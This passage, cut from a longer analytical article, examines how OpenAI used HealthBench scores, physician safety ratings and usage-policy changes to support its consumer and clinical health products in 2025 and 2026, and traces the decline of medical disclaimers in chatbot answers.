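HealthBench Professional gives a better comparison. According to scores in The Decoder, GPT-5.4 scored only about 2 points higher than GPT-5 on that test, so the reasoning models gained little between August 2025 and April 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was another 12 points ahead. Most of the measured progress therefore came after OpenAI published the test.

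### "Clinical standards" in January 2026

ChatGPT Health, announced on 7 January 2026, let people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI started with a small group of early users and kept a waitlist for others. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not eligible.

OpenAI wrote that the model behind the product "is evaluated against clinical standards using HealthBench". HealthBench's criteria are what physicians wanted to see in particular replies. These criteria will often reflect treatment guidelines from medical societies but don't have to, and a reader could easily take "clinical standards" to mean the guidelines themselves. The sentence also omits how well the model did, and a model can be evaluated against standards without meeting them.

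OpenAI then made the stronger claim that this approach "helps ensure the model performs well" on tasks such as explaining lab results, preparing for appointments and interpreting data from wearables. HealthBench covers some of these tasks. Just under 10% of its conversations are about health data, and many others call for a clear explanation to a layperson.

The HealthBench score is much weaker evidence about the new connection to records and apps. In a HealthBench conversation, the model receives only the messages. In ChatGPT Health, it might have to find one relevant blood test among several years of results, or detect that the person has stopped taking a tablet on their medication list. In July, Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, described this as a further stage of testing. "Now we are evaluating the model's capability to do this with connected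 information," she told reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI may have done some of this testing before January, but its launch text cited only HealthBench.

The same text states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the claim about clinical standards, since a leaflet on blood pressure can meet high standards without replacing an appointment.

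OpenAI says it doesn't intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis, but HealthBench tests models partly on conversations in which people ask for a diagnosis, including one where a user demands to know what is causing a headache. OpenAI was right to include them, because people ask chatbots such questions whatever the product is for. If someone tells ChatGPT Health that they get dizzy on standing and it replies that the likely cause is orthostatic hypotension, they will probably feel they have received a diagnosis. OpenAI's statement of intent doesn't help them judge how far to trust that reply.

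### A warning for hospitals

A day later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace for hospitals and similar organisations. OpenAI (2026) presented its scores more carefully this time, warning that its results on a set of difficult professional tasks from HealthBench Consensus "should not be interpreted as percentage accuracy". The warning would have been at least as useful in the GPT-5 announcement, which put a percentage sign after its HealthBench score and had a much larger and less expert audience.

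For the hospital launch, OpenAI also cited a study with Penda Health in which an assistant built on its models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment during routine primary care. The company described this as early evidence of what AI can do with safeguards and oversight by clinicians. Those conditions suit a hospital product, but someone using ChatGPT Health at home has no clinician checking the reply, so the study gives much less support to that product's launch the day before.

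GPT-5.2 also did better than human baselines in every healthcare role covered by GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from paid work. The result is relevant to a hospital that wants help with documents, though the announcement didn't present it as evidence about patients' health.

### Scores of 59.0 and 99.6% for the same product

ChatGPT for Clinicians came out in April 2026 with a score of 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, well above the score of the physicians OpenAI compared it with. Before the release, OpenAI's physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget.

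Both figures could be right. The benchmark's tasks are unusually hard, and a reply loses points for anything useful it leaves out. A short, correct answer to a routine question might earn 59% of a rubric's points and still count as safe and accurate.

The 99.6% is easier for a clinician to understand and describes something closer to a normal working day. If each conversation produced one rated response, about 28 responses fell short. At that rate, a clinician who asked 20 questions a day would get a faulty answer about once every two and a half working weeks. How much this matters depends on whether the fault was a wrong page number or a wrong dose, and the combined rating doesn't distinguish between them.

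The raters were advisers to OpenAI and may have shared its idea of a good answer. They could also have missed errors when looking up subjects they didn't know well. Still, 6,924 conversations is a large test, and a tool that often made obvious mistakes would not have received that rating.

OpenAI said that the product was designed "to support clinicians with information, not replace their judgment or expertise". Its help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, adds that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently as appropriate. Clinicians can realistically do this, but a similar instruction protects patients much less, because they may not know what to verify or where.

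### The "substantial step forward" of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI announced "a substantial step forward in health" with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users. Six weeks earlier, it had published the model's health scores in a system card. All these figures include the correction for length:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
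| GPT-5.1 Instant | 37.6 | 49.6 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.7 | 50.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 | 49.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 51.4 | 22.9 |

The size of an improvement depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. OpenAI's June announcement compared GPT-5.5 Instant with the model it replaced, GPT-5.3 Instant, and the newer model scored 5.5 points higher on HealthBench Professional. But GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 4.7 points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, so most of the gain made up for an earlier decline. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of 525 tasks.

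On the other tests, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on HealthBench and 2.7 points higher on HealthBench Hard, where it was still slightly behind GPT-5.2 Instant. In May, OpenAI summarised these results as "generally improved" performance, which describes them better than "substantial".

The comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant was reasonable in one way, because free users had been getting that model since March and would have noticed the improvement over it. Users who remembered GPT-5.1 Instant would have seen a smaller improvement.

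OpenAI also wrote in June that on its most challenging health evaluations, the free model now performed comparably to its frontier Thinking models, which reason for longer before answering. This is hard to reconcile with the published scores on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4, which exists only as a Thinking model, scored 48.1 in April. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 in May, almost 10 points lower.

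One possible explanation is that OpenAI improved the model between May and June, but the June announcement uses the same name, dates the model's release to May and mentions no later version. OpenAI does sometimes update a model without renaming it, and it warns in its system cards that scores for older models may therefore differ from those published at launch. So a change is possible, but the simplest reading is that both documents describe the same model.

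The June claim rested on an aggregate of several health evaluations, including HealthBench Professional, so it seems more likely that GPT-5.5 Instant trailed on that test and did well on the others. The Thinking models may also have run at a lower reasoning setting in June than in April. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing each model's score on each test and the settings used.

### The 71% fall in flagged factual problems

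The June announcement cited better evidence than HealthBench scores. The physician panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to those written by older models and by physicians. OpenAI also automatically monitors real health conversations for possible factual problems, and reported that the share of responses with at least one such problem fell by 71% in two months.

Those two months began in mid-April, when free users still had GPT-5.3 Instant, and ended after GPT-5.5 Instant had replaced it. The new model probably caused much of the fall. Other changes, such as better web search or a different mix of questions, could also have contributed.

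This result is compatible with the small gain on HealthBench, because a rubric can only penalise errors that the physicians thought of in advance. If a reply about blood-pressure tablets includes an invented statistic that no criterion covers, the HealthBench score stays the same, but a monitor that checks facts might flag the statistic. The May system card also reported significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including one made up of medical, legal and financial questions. That makes a real improvement in accuracy more plausible.

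A 71% fall in the rate of flagged problems does not show how common they were to begin with. If one response in 10 had a flagged problem in April, about one in 34 did in June. If the April rate was one in 1,000, the June rate was about one in 3,400. Per billion responses, that leaves 29 million with a flagged problem in the first case and 290,000 in the second. OpenAI put its health traffic at billions of messages a week, so the difference matters a great deal to the public.

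The flags come from an automatic system, so some will be false alarms and some errors will go unnoticed. If the new model phrases its mistakes in ways the monitor catches less often, the fall would look larger than it was. Physicians could test for this by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged responses at the start and end of the period.

### Health in ChatGPT

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began letting logged-in US users aged 18 and over, on free and paid plans, connect their health records. OpenAI reported that every GPT‑5.6 model "outperformed GPT‑5.5 on HealthBench Professional" but gave no scores in the announcement.

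This result was for a model that many of the launch's intended users did not have. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as available to paid users and GPT-5.5 Instant as the model for people on the free plan. Free users who read the result learned that subscribers had a better model.

The most relevant evidence was that physicians had extensively tested the new feature with connected health data before release. HealthBench couldn't provide that kind of testing in January. OpenAI said the physician testing was meant to measure and improve performance and safety, but published no results from it in the announcement.

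OpenAI described the limits more specifically than before. It repeated that ChatGPT can make mistakes and doesn't replace professionals, and encouraged people to check important information. It also warned that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, for example by still listing a medication someone has stopped taking. A missing medication matters just as much for someone with new dizziness. A tablet they started last week may not be in the records yet, and ChatGPT may not ask about it if the list looks complete.

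OpenAI also found that its early users had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the separate Health area. The company therefore let ChatGPT use connected information in any conversation, with the user's permission. It might now consider an allergy when recommending a restaurant. A mistake there could put someone in hospital, but a benchmark made of health questions is unlikely to include restaurant recommendations.

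At the press briefing, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, gave two figures that were not in the written announcement. She said the latest GPT-5 models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time.

If both rates were exactly 99% and 100 of every 10,000 health conversations involved an emergency, ChatGPT would send 99 of those 100 people to emergency care and miss one. It would also send 99 of the other 9,900 people there unnecessarily. That would be an excellent result for a tool that can't examine anyone. But Alexander was describing performance on OpenAI's own evaluations, and Fierce Healthcare reports neither the number of cases nor how patients described their symptoms. If most of the test emergencies were as obvious as crushing chest pain, the rate for emergencies with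 vaguer symptoms could be much lower.

### From safe answers to safe actions

For its autumn launches, OpenAI relied on physicians' safety ratings instead of HealthBench. In September, it let organisations connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic, a widely used patient-record system. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians evaluated responses across 27 uses, such as reviewing medications or preparing for a visit. Of their 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe" and about 39 were not.

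The same release added a plugin for nine official sources of healthcare data. In a separate evaluation, physicians rated the accuracy of more than 93% of responses as "good" or better for each of the five sources tested. The announcement gives no results for the other four. It also doesn't define "safe", but the lower figure for accuracy suggests that an imperfect response can still count as safe.

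In November, OpenAI released agents that operate healthcare software by clicking and typing, as an employee would. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that a clinician has recommended and an insurer must authorise. The agent can find the relevant information in the patient's record and enter it on the insurer's website. OpenAI made these abilities available to developers, organisations using ChatGPT for Healthcare and individual users of ChatGPT for Clinicians.

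The headline result came from simulated tasks that physicians based on a clinic's inbox and the model GPT-6 Astra carried out. In one, the model reads a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafts ibuprofen instructions and cast-care advice for the child's carer. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of 325 tasks as clinically safe. Physicians made 646 assessments, about two per task, and found the work very or extremely helpful in 93% of them.

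A rounded score of 99% on 325 tasks means that two to four results were unsafe. If three were, the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.7% because of statistical uncertainty alone. A clinic that gave the agent 100 such messages a day could expect one unsafe result every five days at the lower rate and almost three a day at the higher one.

This is why the limit matters more here than in the earlier launches. In the fracture example, the agent leaves the message unsent and the chart note unsigned until a clinician approves them. A clinician who reads the draft properly should catch a wrong dose, but people tend to read less carefully after several hundred good drafts in a row. A test that rates only the agent's work can't measure how many errors the clinician misses.

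OpenAI also ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort. A clinic that chose a lower setting to save money would be relying on a result from a higher setting than the one it uses. The figure for inbox tasks may not apply to insurance requests, where the typical mistake would delay a scan rather than harm someone directly.

The 99% from November isn't comparable to the 99.1% from September or the 99.6% from April either. Drafting a message and filing it correctly takes more steps than answering a question, so the same percentage is probably harder to achieve.

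### How other developers use health scores

In the same period, Google announced Gemini for healthcare, an assistant for healthcare organisations, and mainly promised that it would reduce paperwork. The assistant collects information from health records, billing systems and official guidelines, and suggests next steps. Engadget's report on the launch, *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork*, mentions no benchmark score. Google gave an assurance about how people would use the product, saying that "consequential decisions" would remain "in qualified hands".

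A HealthBench score would have added little to that announcement, since good answers to patients' questions are weak evidence that a system can handle billing. But a hospital would want to know how often the assistant copies the wrong information from a record. OpenAI's test of 325 tasks has limits, but it gives a buyer more evidence than a promise of human oversight does.

In 2025, Microsoft did roughly the opposite, publishing a striking comparison between physicians and its diagnostic system, a research project that the public couldn't use. The result was therefore a less urgent safety concern, but it still shaped expectations of what medical AI could do.

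Anthropic uses HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark, to present its own models in its system cards. OpenAI's choices, such as how many conversations each theme gets, therefore also affect how a competitor's models look. Anthropic's use of the benchmark helps OpenAI's credibility too, because a company that wanted only to flatter its own products would be unlikely to publish a test on which rivals can beat them.

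### Was there a score that would have stopped a launch?

OpenAI didn't state a minimum health score for release in its announcements of these products, and the press coverage of the April and November launches doesn't mention one either. The company may have internal standards that it doesn't publish. But the public sees results only after the decision to release, and can't tell whether 59.0 was well above a required score or whether there was a required score at all.

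OpenAI does use thresholds for other risks. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks, defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company treated GPT-5.5 Instant as having reached that level and applied extra safeguards. Those thresholds identify when a model is capable enough to be dangerous, whereas a health threshold would set a minimum level of performance.

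OpenAI has also used minimum standards outside health. At the GPT-5 launch, it wrote that ChatGPT's new preset personalities all met or exceeded its internal "bar" for avoiding flattery. In the May 2026 system card, it referred to a "safety bar" for disallowed content. When GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor at refusing sexual content, the company reported the decline and added a separate safeguard to the product. It could do the same for health, for example by promising extra checks on emergency advice whenever a new model scores lower on that theme.

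The history of the Instant models suggests that a lower health score wasn't enough to stop a release. GPT-5.3 Instant scored below GPT-5.2 Instant on all three tests in the June comparison. Its largest decline compared with GPT-5.1 Instant was on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI published that test in April, a month after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, so it may not have had this result in time. The drop on the original HealthBench was just 1 point, which many users would accept in exchange for replies about a fifth shorter.

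The best argument for releasing a model without a fixed pass mark is that hundreds of millions of people were already asking ChatGPT about their health. If GPT-5.5 Instant gave better answers than GPT-5.3 Instant, withholding it for missing a target would have left free users with the worse model. Being better than the version it replaces is a sensible test for an upgrade, as long as the improvement is real and no important group of patients does worse.

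The argument is weaker when a product adds a new ability instead of replacing an older version. Before January 2026, there was no older version of ChatGPT Health to replace, and a clinic without an agent already has staff answering its messages. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Health with a small group for half a year before offering it to all US adults, and it had the November agents leave their drafts for a clinician. Both precautions are arguably more useful than a pass mark on HealthBench, because they can reveal problems that the rubrics don't cover.

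OpenAI's broader case is about access to care. Alexander pointed out that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, and that many people can't get good care in time and go to the internet for help anyway. She was responding in part to a lawsuit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He has asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe. Alexander replied that treating chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions is an oversimplification and could keep a beneficial tool from people who need it.

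She is right that many things can delay treatment, and that blocking a useful product harms people who never appear in a lawsuit. But she could give the same reply whether ChatGPT's advice was excellent or poor, so it can't replace evidence about quality. The access argument also depends on ChatGPT being better than what people would otherwise use, which for many is a search engine. The figures OpenAI cited at these launches compare its models with older models, competitors and physicians, or report how often physicians judged the output safe. Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who use a web search would test Alexander's argument much more directly.

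## Whether the evidence came before the rules and warnings were loosened

If good test results led OpenAI to relax its rules on medical answers, the results must have come first. Test results did mostly come before the health products. But OpenAI had probably softened the main clause of its usage policy more than a year before it released HealthBench in May 2025. By the end of 2024, its models' answers had also almost stopped including a warning that the model wasn't a doctor.

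### The usage policy from 2023 to 2026

| Version | OpenAI's wording on medical advice |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | No "telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition" |
| 10 January 2024 | Probably the same as in January 2025 |
| 29 January 2025 | No "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" where this could harm others |
| 29 October 2025 | No "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved |
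| 20 November 2026 | No "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of the kind that needs a licence, with the same exception |

The 2023 version was the strictest. OpenAI also prohibited "providing instructions on how to cure or treat a health condition", which might have ruled out even the tip to stand up slowly. It allowed tailored legal and financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but made no such exception for health. Consumer products in medicine had to carry a disclaimer that they used AI and that it had limitations.

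The later ban on "tailored" advice left much more room for general information. A start-up's app could explain the common causes of dizziness to anyone, but it might have broken the rule by telling one user that their new medication was the cause. CTV News quotes this clause from the January 2025 version, but it probably dates from January 2024. In its changelog, OpenAI says the January 2024 update was meant to make the policies clearer and more specific to each service, while it describes the January 2025 update only as clarifying what the law already prohibits.

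In October 2025, OpenAI limited the clause to advice that requires a licence, so a personalised walking plan would probably be allowed. Medicine now had the kind of exception that law and finance had in 2023. This version no longer contained the separate requirement for a disclaimer in consumer medical products. OpenAI still prohibited customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

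OpenAI may have enforced its rules more strictly than their wording suggests. In *API usage policy*, a thread on its developer forum, the developer of a health app describes asking the company's legal team for approval. The team was content with the app but wanted more than a disclaimer. The app could give only general information, not medical recommendations, and couldn't store personal data. This is one developer's account, and OpenAI may have treated other apps differently.

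The current version covers only people who build or offer tools for others, who were probably always the intended target. OpenAI dropped the words "legal or medical", but this makes little difference because practising medicine still requires a licence.

Other parts of the new policy are tighter. Customers may no longer state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials. The rule on high-stakes decisions now also covers actions, including submissions and transactions. This matters for the healthcare agents OpenAI released the same month, which can fill in an insurer's form. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the extension to actions as a clarification and does not list the rewording of the advice clause.

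Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made no substantive change to its usage policy. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' terms, describes the June 2026 edit as a change to the language list at the top of the page. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) confirms that the previous version stayed in effect until 20 November. OpenAI therefore launched ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians without first loosening the policy.

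### The dispute of October 2025

The October 2025 wording had been public for about a month before it caused a stir. A copy of OpenAI's policy page printed on 3 October already contains the new clause, marked as effective from 29 October. On 3 November, Karan Singhal of OpenAI replied to a post from the betting platform Kalshi announcing that ChatGPT would "no longer provide health or legal advice". Kalshi later deleted the post, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*.

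Singhal wrote that the policy was not new and that the model's behaviour was unchanged. He was right about the main point, because OpenAI had restricted tailored medical advice since at least January, but the wording was new and changed which kinds of advice were covered. A copy of OpenAI's page printed on 7 November has the same clause, so the company didn't revise the wording in response to the confusion.

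OpenAI had merged separate policies for ChatGPT, for developers and for all its services into one document, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*. This caused part of the confusion, because readers who saw the medical clause for the first time could easily think it was new.

Singhal's statement about behaviour is harder to check, because nobody appears to have compared ChatGPT's medical answers just before and after 29 October. OpenAI did change how its model handled mental health conversations that month. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support people in distress, and on 27 October it expanded its written guidance on delusions and mania. These changes made the model more cautious and were unrelated to the clause on licensed advice, so they don't contradict Singhal.

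Lawyers mostly interpreted the new clause as protection for OpenAI. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen described it as an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought it might not work in court. They were discussing legal advice, but the clause also covers medicine.

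Another law firm, Hooper Lundy, points out that the policy change came days before seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, some of which alleged wrongful death. The change was probably not a direct response to those lawsuits, because the October printout shows that OpenAI had published the text about a month before they were filed. The company may still have been worried about lawsuits in general.

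If liability was the motive, the clause is weak evidence of how good OpenAI thought its models were. A company might want this protection because it expects serious errors, or because it expects so much use that even rare errors will lead to lawsuits.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic made a similar change two months before OpenAI's took effect. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes OpenAI's clause as mirroring revisions that Anthropic announced in August 2025. Both companies emphasised human oversight in sensitive areas such as healthcare, law and finance. A rule quoted on OpenAI's forum required professionals in the relevant field to review any medical advice from Claude, Anthropic's model. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's "appropriate involvement", which might not require a professional to review each answer.

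Baker Donelson connects both companies' changes to new state laws. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and approved the message. Since January 2026, it has banned developers from suggesting that an AI holds a medical licence. OpenAI's November 2026 rule on professional credentials closely resembles this ban. Such laws could lead competitors to adopt similar wording at similar times, regardless of how their models scored on health tests.

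In tests from early 2025, Google's Gemini models included disclaimers with medical images far more often than OpenAI's models did. Google's promise to leave consequential healthcare decisions to qualified people resembles the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies.

### How often models gave a disclaimer

A chatbot can warn people that it isn't a doctor, or advise them to see one. Researchers have counted these warnings in different ways and got very different results.

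Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted as warnings only explicit statements that a model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't qualify. Their 500 questions came from common online searches and covered five subjects, including emergencies, medication safety and mental health. Between February and April 2025, they put each question to every model three times through developer interfaces.

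| Year of model's release | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4: 16.5%; GPT-4 Turbo: 14.7% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | GPT-4o: about 1% at most |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5: 0% |

The figure for GPT-4o is an estimate from the 2024 average. If every model counts equally, as the averages for 2023 and 2025 imply, the rates of the nine models released in 2024 add up to about 67.5 percentage points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 57.2 points and two Claude models for 9.8, which leaves about 0.5 points for the other six models combined, including GPT-4o.

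The average of 7.5% misleadingly suggests a gradual decline. Most models released in 2024 hardly ever gave a disclaimer, but one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave them routinely, including in 99% of its answers about test results. Its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave none in answers about test results and included one in only 2.1% of answers overall.

The 2022 baseline is also weak, because it includes only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's disclaimer rate ranged from 80.7% for mental health to 0.3% for medication safety. Someone who asked it about a new blood-pressure tablet would almost never have seen a disclaimer, even in 2022, when disclaimers were supposedly most common.

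Sharma and colleagues also showed the models 1,500 medical images, divided equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't match their detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash has a rate of 68.8% on chest X-rays and about 26% on both mammograms and skin photographs. With Gemini included, the four 2025 models average about 10%.

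OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, gave a disclaimer for 34% of mammograms. The rate fell to 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% for the versions of GPT-4o released in May, August and November 2024. The November version came out six months before HealthBench.

Across all the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This would be expected if developers removed warnings as their models improved. But newer models were both more accurate and less likely to give disclaimers, so other changes over those years could also have produced this pattern. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which design changes caused the decline.

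Advice to see a doctor remained very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 questions that real patients had sent to online doctors. In July 2025, 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the other study, told people to see a doctor without conditions such as "if it gets worse" in 89% of its answers.

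The questions partly explain the high rate. Reis and colleagues selected people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone in person, and recommending a doctor is often the right answer for them. However, a third of the cases were low-urgency, and GPT-4o usually told those people to see a doctor too. A user who gets this advice about every minor complaint may learn to ignore it, although all four models used more urgent language for more urgent cases.

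GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial, and a rate of 97% leaves little doubt about the general pattern.

Two narrower studies show that the rate of disclaimers varies widely with what people ask. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 gave a disclaimer with all 25 written answers about back pain, but with none of its answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues found rates of 1% to 2% for some versions of GPT-4o on other X-rays.

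The safest conclusion is that OpenAI's models became much less likely to add "I am not a doctor" unprompted when answering short, general questions, and that most of this change happened before 2025. For someone who gets dizzy on standing, the missing disclaimer may not matter much if the answer still explains when to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues, however, want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, because a fluent, confident reply can lead people to think a clinician has approved it.

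### OpenAI's rules on warnings and refusals

OpenAI's written instructions for its models never required the disclaimer that disappeared, which said that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already accepted a recommendation to seek qualified help instead. Its example of a good answer about dizziness recommends seeing a doctor but doesn't say that the chatbot isn't one, so Sharma and colleagues would have counted it as having no disclaimer.

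OpenAI kept this wording in October 2025, after HealthBench and the launch of GPT-5. Both versions also mention a general notice in ChatGPT that tells users to check important facts. Tests that use the developer interface don't capture that notice, so they may understate how many warnings ChatGPT users see, although a permanent line on the screen is easy to overlook.

The February version already discouraged answers that consisted mainly of warnings. In one example of a bad answer, a user asks about buying shares, and the chatbot explains that it isn't a licensed adviser without helping the user think the decision through. In another, the chatbot tells someone who may be about to kill themselves, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one". OpenAI wanted the model to respond with empathy and offer specific sources of help. These examples predate HealthBench by three months, and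 they are a good argument that a disclaimer can be a poor substitute for care.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several later changes. In September 2025, the company adopted a new approach to how its models should refuse requests, called safe completion. It expected this to make responses near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. In October and December, it added guidance on mental health and on teenagers that made the rules more protective. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

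OpenAI made the clearest move against warnings on 3 March 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". It attributed the changes to user feedback and said they addressed problems that don't always show up in benchmarks. The announcement wasn't specifically about health, and advice about medicines may need caveats that a recipe doesn't.

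GPT-5.3 Instant also scored lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's health tests. Removing caveats may not have caused the drop, since the model changed in other ways too. But a better health score can't have been the reason for removing them.

The release notes also help explain why GPT-5.5 Instant's health scores from May 2026 were lower than OpenAI's June announcement implied. On 28 May, OpenAI updated the model to improve its style and quality and reduce overly long responses, so the June claim was about a slightly different model from the one scored in May.

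### The dates side by side

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Usage policy | OpenAI bans telling people whether they have a health condition |
| 2023 | Evidence | Researchers report GPT-4's results on medical exam questions |
| 2023 | Behaviour | GPT-4 gives a disclaimer in 16.5% of answers |
| January 2024 | Usage policy | OpenAI probably switches to a ban on "tailored" advice |
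| November 2024 | Behaviour | The latest GPT-4o gives no disclaimers with mammograms |
| February 2025 | Model Spec | OpenAI asks for a disclaimer, a referral or both |
| Early 2025 | Behaviour | GPT-4.5 gives no disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions |
| May 2025 | Evidence | OpenAI releases HealthBench |
| August 2025 | Launch | OpenAI promotes GPT-5 for health questions |
| September 2025 | Model Spec | OpenAI adopts safe completion |
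| October 2025 | Usage policy | OpenAI limits the ban to advice that requires a licence |
| January 2026 | Launch | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Health to early users and ChatGPT for Healthcare to organisations |
| March 2026 | Behaviour | OpenAI reduces caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant |
| April 2026 | Evidence and launch | OpenAI releases HealthBench Professional and ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| June 2026 | Evidence | Physicians rate GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians |
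| July 2026 | Launch | OpenAI offers Health in ChatGPT to US adults |
| November 2026 | Usage policy and launch | OpenAI rewords the advice clause and releases healthcare agents |

The table is compatible with three explanations. The evidence may have led OpenAI to loosen its approach, OpenAI may have loosened it first and produced evidence later, or heavy public use may have led to both. The dates can rule out some causes but can't establish a motive. The best explanation also differs between the usage policy, the models' behaviour and the products.

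### Written rules

If OpenAI made the switch to "tailored" advice in January 2024, HealthBench can't have prompted it, because the benchmark came out 16 months later. Medical exam scores could have played a part, since GPT-4 had done well on exam questions the year before. But OpenAI said it wanted to make its guidance clearer, and a ban on telling anyone that they have a health condition was hard to reconcile with a chatbot that people could ask about anything.

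The October 2025 change came five months after HealthBench, so the benchmark could have influenced it, but other causes seem more likely. OpenAI was merging several documents, Anthropic had just made a similar revision, and states were passing laws on AI in healthcare. OpenAI also insisted on a licensed professional, which a company acting on excellent test results would have had little reason to do. The removal of the disclaimer requirement for consumer products is the change HealthBench is most likely to have influenced, but only if OpenAI made it in October 2025 rather than in an earlier revision.

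By November 2026, OpenAI had far more evidence about its models' medical answers, but it used the update partly to place more limits on automated actions. It also has stricter terms for one of its most specialised products. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT for Healthcare Use Restrictions* quotes a clause that forbids clinicians from using the product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. ConductAtlas suggests that OpenAI may want to keep the product outside the FDA's rules for medical devices, in which case the restriction is based on the law rather than on test scores.

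### Model behaviour

OpenAI's models had largely stopped giving explicit disclaimers before HealthBench was published. Google's and xAI's models did the same in answers to written questions, although neither company had an obvious reason to follow an unpublished OpenAI benchmark. Competition for users is a better explanation, because people tend to find repeated warnings annoying and every developer could see this in its own feedback. The models' rising exam scores may also have made developers more comfortable with the change.

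OpenAI could have had early HealthBench results before May 2025. Physicians on the project edited replies from September 2024 models, so some of the work may have taken place that autumn. OpenAI is much less likely to have had results by May 2024, when it released a version of GPT-4o that added disclaimers to its answers about mammograms about a third as often as GPT-4 Turbo had.

Training towards health rubrics may also have reinforced the pattern later. If a rubric awards points for explaining when to see a doctor but none for the statement "I am not a doctor", training on it would not encourage a model to include the statement. Under the length correction that OpenAI now uses, the extra words would even lower the score by a fraction of a point. To test this, researchers could add a one-sentence disclaimer to each answer in a HealthBench sample and see whether the scores change.

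User feedback is the best-supported explanation for the cut in caveats in March 2026, because OpenAI gave that reason at the time. It is reasonable to make responses less annoying, but feedback is a poor guide to which medical warnings are useful, because someone who finds a warning patronising can complain at once, while someone who gets to hospital in time because of it may never rate the conversation.

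### Product scope

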